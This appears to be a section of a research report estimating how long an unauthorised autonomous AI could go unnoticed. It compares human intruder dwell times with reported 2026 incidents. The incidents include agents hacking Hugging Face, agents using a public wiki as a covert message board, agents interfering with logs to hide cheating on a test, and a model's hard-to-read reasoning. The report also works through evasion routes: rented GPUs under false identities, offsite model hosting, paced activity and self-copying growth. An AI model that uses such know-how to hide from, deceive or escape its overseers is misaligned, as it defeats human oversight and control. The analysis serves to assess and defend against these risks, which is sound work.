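It is hard to predict how a target's size affects dwell time. In a list of costly breaches compiled by Farhang and Grossklags, eight large organisations, nearly all with more than 10,000 employees, took a median of three and a half months to discover the breach, while seven smaller ones took a median of a year. Fifteen breaches are too few to settle the matter, however, and Sophos's mostly small clients have a shorter median dwell time than Mandiant's. That may be partly because Sophos continuously monitors many of its clients.

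| Comparison | Result | Roughly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware and espionage at Mandiant's clients | 9 and 122 days | None of the four | Aim, skill, target and equipment |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Anthropic's single agents | Noticed within days; unnoticed for months by the two victims known | Aim | Target, equipment and possibly skill |
| The Cyber Partisans' destructive attacks and their quiet one | Obvious at once; nearly two years | Skill | Aim, target and possibly equipment |
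| Port sweep and messages on OpenAI's systems | Alert; apparently no alert | Aim, skill, target and equipment | Kind of action |
| Zero-day attacks on few and many computers | Longer for many | None of the four | Aim, skill, target and equipment |

The comparison within OpenAI's systems controls for the most differences, because similar agents were behind both the port sweep and the messages, in the same research environment. It is good evidence that some actions are far more noticeable than others. But it compares alerts, not dwell times, and OpenAI rebuilt the server after the port sweep and before most of the messages.

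An experiment could separate the effect of an intruder's activity level from that of other factors. Red teams could attack a group of similar companies with the companies' agreement but without their security staff knowing. All the teams would use the same tools and entry point, but a random half would work at a tenth of the usual pace. If the detection rate at one pace were double the rate at the other, the experiment would need about 65 detections for an 80% chance of showing the difference. Teams would have to stay for months to learn anything about the slow intrusions, whereas Mandiant's red teams typically reach their objectives within a week.

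## How long a small autonomous AI could go unnoticed

Dwell times suggest that a small AI system running without permission could stay in a network for months. Quiet intruders can stay that long, and the AI could be just as quiet.

The first premise is well supported. Half of the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had lasted more than 122 days, and Velvet Ant went unnoticed for nearly ten years. Intrusions that nobody has found may have lasted even longer. But experienced teams working for governments carried out most of the longest intrusions, so the premise describes what a very good intruder can do.

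Whether an AI could avoid detection as well as a spy is much less certain, because nobody has measured it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that the thousands of actions in the attack on Hugging Face show how much activity there was, not how often such activity is detected. Any estimate for an AI therefore has to start from data on human intruders and adjust for the differences.

The argument also assumes that the AI could keep itself running for months. A spy's back door needs very little computing power, while an AI needs a lot whenever it is working. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI agents could not yet operate alone for long periods, and that only laboratory tests had shown them persisting despite attempts to shut them down. The July attack made that judgement partly out of date, because OpenAI's agents kept joint projects going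 for days while individual agents started and stopped. But those agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI kept starting new agents.

An AI counts as unnoticed here until someone spots the unauthorised activity, even if they don't realise that an AI is behind it.

### In someone else's network

Dwell times apply most directly to an AI that breaks into another organisation's network, because the staff and tools that look for human intruders would also have to find the AI. The main difference is that the AI needs more computing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, copied itself across four machines in a test. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model of that size needs about 14 GB of memory, plus a graphics chip (GPU) to run at a useful speed. The routers, firewalls and other appliances where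 the BRICKSTORM and UNC3524 intruders hid rarely have that much memory or a GPU.

The AI would probably have to run on servers or workstations instead. These usually have security software, and their users may notice when a machine slows down. Programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency run the same risk of being noticed. One such program set off the alert that exposed two quieter groups of intruders on the same mail server. That is only one case, and the antivirus software may have recognised the program's file rather than its workload.

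An AI could also run its model elsewhere and keep only a small connection in the victim's network. That connection might be about as hard to detect as a spy's back door, so 122 days would be a reasonable estimate of how long it would go unnoticed. But the AI would also need computers in a second place, and their owner might notice first. If the median were 122 days in each place, the median time until someone noticed the AI in either place would be 61 days.

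AI systems have also tended to generate a lot of activity. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

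Anyone who monitors failed logins could notice thousands of them. But Gaudette also said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff, funding and visibility to monitor their networks effectively. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, adds that AI intrusions don't follow the stages that defenders learn to spot. Even an AI that causes thousands of failed logins could therefore go unnoticed for a long time in a network that nobody monitors.

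Similarly, by 26 May OpenAI's agents were using an old, public German-language wiki as a message board and imitating one of its administrators. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that this became public only in early September, about 100 days later, although OpenAI seems to have known for months. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers then looked for similar traces and found them on several more websites. The 100 days are not a dwell time, because OpenAI apparently knew and the wiki's administrator may have known too. But the messages escaped wider notice even though they were in plain view, so avoiding that notice took no special skill.

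For an AI that runs on the victim's own computers, Mandiant's overall median of 14 days is a better starting estimate than 122 days. The 122-day figure fits only if the AI can run without those computers and is about as careful as a spy.

### On rented computers

An AI could rent computers from a cloud company under a false identity. Ordinary dwell times don't apply, because there is no break-in and the company has accepted the AI as a customer. The closest comparison is the median dwell time of 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who also gain access by lying about their identity and then mostly behave as their employers expect.

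The comparison probably underestimates how long an AI could go unnoticed as a paying cloud customer. An employer sees a worker's output and talks to the worker, and either can arouse suspicion. A cloud company may never speak to most of its customers, and many of them rent GPUs to run AI models. Constant computing could expose an AI on an office network, but it is normal for a customer renting GPUs.

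Ordinary security tools are also less useful on rented computers, because the customer largely decides what runs on them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that tools such as firewalls and endpoint detection may be insufficient against an AI that has escaped human control. It recommends that governments and others share more information, partly by tracking computing resources. Identity checks and billing records would be the main ways to notice an AI that otherwise did nothing suspicious.

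However, the IT workers earn a salary, and an AI would have to find money to rent GPUs. Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour. With $5,000, an AI could run on one GPU for 104 days or on an eight-GPU server for 13 days. The largest models may need several such servers, and ten servers would use up the money in 31 hours. An AI that earned nothing might therefore shut down before anyone noticed it.

AI systems have a mixed record at earning money. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of the four runs. But four days is a short time to start a business, and newer models are better. According to Cohesity's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had set a record in a year-long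 simulation of a vending-machine business.

Earning money also makes an AI more noticeable. In the simulation, Claude Opus 5 increasingly failed to respond when customers asked for refunds. Real customers would complain to their bank or the payment company, which could then investigate who ran the business. An AI that started with a lot of money could avoid this risk for a while, as could one whose costs a person secretly paid. But that person would know about the AI and could reveal it or make mistakes.

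The 122-day figure is therefore only a rough guide. Being an ordinary customer would lengthen the AI's stay, and needing money would probably shorten it, but there are no data on the size of either effect.

### Inside the AI developer

An AI could also run without permission on its own developer's computers, where it wouldn't need money or have to break in. It would be hard to pick out among the developer's other agents. Liu reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the July test.

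The developer is better able to notice than a cloud company or an ordinary victim, because it can keep transcripts of what its agents write and do. Before the July attack, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) listed many cases of agents exceeding their instructions or deceiving users. No agent in these cases had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

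David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a Claude model trying to start an unauthorised deployment. 80,000 Hours reports that Rein expected staff to catch such a model within a few days, or weeks at most. Any single action might escape notice, but the model would need many to achieve anything important.

OpenAI took longer than that, 14 or 46 days, to notice its agents' message board, even though those agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. Rein's estimate also presumably assumes that staff would act on what they saw, and OpenAI's responders at first did not.

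According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at four leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised deployment in early 2026, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. One reason was that the agents judged stealth poorly. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which the best models inside Anthropic did little better than chance at telling 16 effective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones.

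These limits may not last. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR expected unauthorised deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. By July, OpenAI's agents were spending days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

Monitoring may also become less informative, because much of it depends on reading the reasoning that models write down, and that reasoning may become harder to understand. At the same Senate hearing, Senator Gallego of Arizona asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months," meaning that it had already happened. Researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand.

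### Mistakes and patience

To go unnoticed for long, an AI has to avoid obvious mistakes every day. Suppose an AI is otherwise as quiet as a spy, with a median dwell time of 122 days, but has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that gives it away. Its median dwell time falls to 44 days. With a 0.1% daily chance, it falls to 104 days.

Some of the mistakes AIs have made so far would have been obvious to anyone. When Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Scheduling errors also closed the shop for three days. The AI was not trying to hide, but a hidden one would need the same everyday judgement to deal with landlords, customers and banks.

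An AI also has some advantages over people. It doesn't get bored, and it has no staff whom the police could arrest or persuade to talk. Having no staff would help most in comparison with criminal groups. Government spies working from their own country already run little risk of arrest, so the 122-day median for espionage partly reflects that advantage.

Patience could matter more. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), early attempts by AI systems to gain power may leave obvious traces, but more capable systems may learn to pace their activity and disguise it as legitimate. In the Russian healthcare case, one of the intruders' components opened a connection for only an hour a week. An AI could be similarly inactive, but it would get little done and would still have to pay for any computers it kept.

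An AI also needs a reason to wait. The agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test, so they had no use for access a year later. METR's progress report says that its staff knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Without a long-term aim, an AI would probably act quickly, like a hurried criminal, rather than stay hidden like a spy.

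### The effect of growth

*Signals in the Noise* notes that an AI with more computing becomes more capable, which gives it a reason to spread. But spreading also gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose an AI starts on one machine and doubles its number of machines every *D* days. If defenders would take a median of *M* days to notice any single machine, and each machine is equally and independently detectable, the median time until they notice the first one is

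*D* × log₂(1 + 0.693*M*/*D*)

If the median time to discovery is 122 days for an AI on one machine, and the AI doubles the number of machines it occupies every 30 days, the median time to first discovery falls to 58 days. By then the AI is on about four machines.

| Number of machines doubles every | First discovery if one machine's median is 14 days | If it is 122 days | If it is 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
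| Never | 14 days | 122 days | 10 years |
| Year | 14 days | 110 days | 3 years |
| 90 days | 13 days | 86 days | 14 months |
| 30 days | 12 days | 58 days | 6 months |
| 7 days | 9 days | 26 days | 2 months |

Growth shortens the time to first discovery most for an AI that hides well. It makes little difference to one that defenders would find within two weeks, because that AI has no time to spread. For an AI that doubles every month, a thirtyfold increase in the median time to detect a single copy, from 122 days to ten years, only delays the first discovery from two months to six.

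If the copies all rely on the same gap in defenders' monitoring, as the SolarWinds and BRICKSTORM intruders did, the first discovery comes later than the table indicates.

Finding one copy may not lead defenders to the others. If each discovery removes only one copy, a median dwell time of 122 days means defenders remove about 0.6% of the copies per day, while copying adds 2.3%. The number of copies still doubles about every 40 days. Defenders have about a one in four chance of happening to remove every copy early on, while there are only a few. Otherwise, the number of copies tends to shrink only if the median dwell time is shorter than the time the copies would take to double without removals.

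This helps settle part of a disagreement among AI safety researchers about whether authorities could shut down a population of self-copying AIs. Some think this would be difficult, because GPUs are scattered around the world and can be rented with few identity checks, and because hundreds of separate groups of AIs could each survive the discovery of the others. Others commonly reply that AIs become easier to detect as they do more work, and that authorities could make it hard for them to buy computing power. Both sides can be right, because growth makes an early first discovery likely, but that discovery ends the growth only if it leads defenders to the other copies.

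Defenders would quickly notice a very large population of autonomous AIs. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes about 100,000 self-copying AIs by November 2026. If defenders took a median of 122 days to notice each one, they would find about 570 a day. A handful of AIs with the same median could easily go unnoticed for weeks.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders also use AI, as Hugging Face and Anthropic did in 2026. It should help them most with warning signs that nobody has time to review, such as the early alert that staff at the US federal agency missed.

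If AI tripled the detection rate everywhere, the overall median would fall from 14 days to about five and the espionage median from 122 days to 41. The real improvement will probably be less even. AI is of limited use on edge devices because they lack records for it to read. The utilities that lack staff and funding may also be slow to buy new tools.

In the model, steady improvement in detection has the same effect as growth in the number of machines. If the detection rate for an AI on one machine doubles every year, the "Year" row of the table applies. A median stay of 122 days falls only to 110, because most of the stay is over before defences have improved much, while a median of ten years falls to three. AI-assisted defence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt very long stays than to doubt stays of a few months.

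Attackers may improve just as quickly, since they can use similar models. Defenders also have to trust the AI that helps them, which is difficult if it could be the same model as the intruder. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, provided analysis for the investigation of the July attack. The investigators had not noticed the model lying but were not confident they would have detected it, according to a caveat quoted by Platformer, a technology newsletter.

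### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, thinks AI agents will soon be much better at staying hidden. In August 2026, Cotra predicted that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a covert, persistent deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and put little effort into deceiving people, but Cotra thinks they could easily have done so if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

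The forecast is plausible because the agents had already cooperated in large numbers and falsified some of their records. But it covers only whether agents could establish such a deployment, not how long it would last. "Persistent" could mean two weeks or two years. The METR tests from earlier in 2026 suggest that staying hidden was harder for agents than getting started.

The forecast also depends on AI companies, which could make a hidden deployment much harder to set up by isolating their tests properly and acting on alerts, even if their models become more capable. The July agents could not have attacked Hugging Face from computers with no outside connection.

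Moody calls the word "rogue", as applied to these incidents, an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. This usefully warns against assuming that an agent wants to survive or escape. It matters less for how long an agent could go unnoticed, because a program that keeps running to pursue a badly designed goal can be just as hard to find as one that is trying to escape.

A hidden deployment may already have happened. The Peak quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that the public evidence is consistent with OpenAI's agents having set up lasting hidden deployments after 12 July. This is true, partly because the independent investigation covered activity only up to 13 July, but the evidence is also consistent with no such deployment. OpenAI shut down the experimental models later that month, which makes a surviving deployment less likely. METR tentatively planned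 to repeat its assessment of AI companies in late 2026, and the results would test both Patel's suspicion and Cotra's forecast more directly.

### Rough ranges

The ranges below are estimates, based on judgement, of the median time until someone first notices an AI system of late 2026, so individual cases could be much shorter or longer. The estimates for quiet AIs assume that the AI can keep itself running.

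| Scenario | Judgement of the median | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many busy agents in a closely monitored network | 1 day to 1 week | Hugging Face noticed in about 2 to 4 days; the median for Sophos's monitored clients is 2 days | Fairly good |
| One AI running on an ordinary company's servers | 1 week to 1 month | Mandiant's overall median is 14 days; constant computing adds noise | Moderate |
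| A small foothold on unwatched equipment, with the model running elsewhere | 2 months to over a year | The espionage median is 122 days and the BRICKSTORM average 393; a second owner could also notice | Weak, because it assumes a spy's skill |
| Rented computers under a false identity, without growth | 1 month to over a year, if the money lasts | The median for North Korean IT workers is 122 days | Weak, because cloud companies and employers notice different things |
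| A small unauthorised deployment inside an AI developer | A few days to 2 months | Rein expected days or weeks; OpenAI took 14 or 46 days to notice its agents' message board | Moderate, but from only two companies |
| Quiet copies that double in number every month | 1 to 6 months until the first discovery | The growth calculation gives 58 days from a 122-day median and 6 months from a ten-year one | Weak, because it rests on a model |
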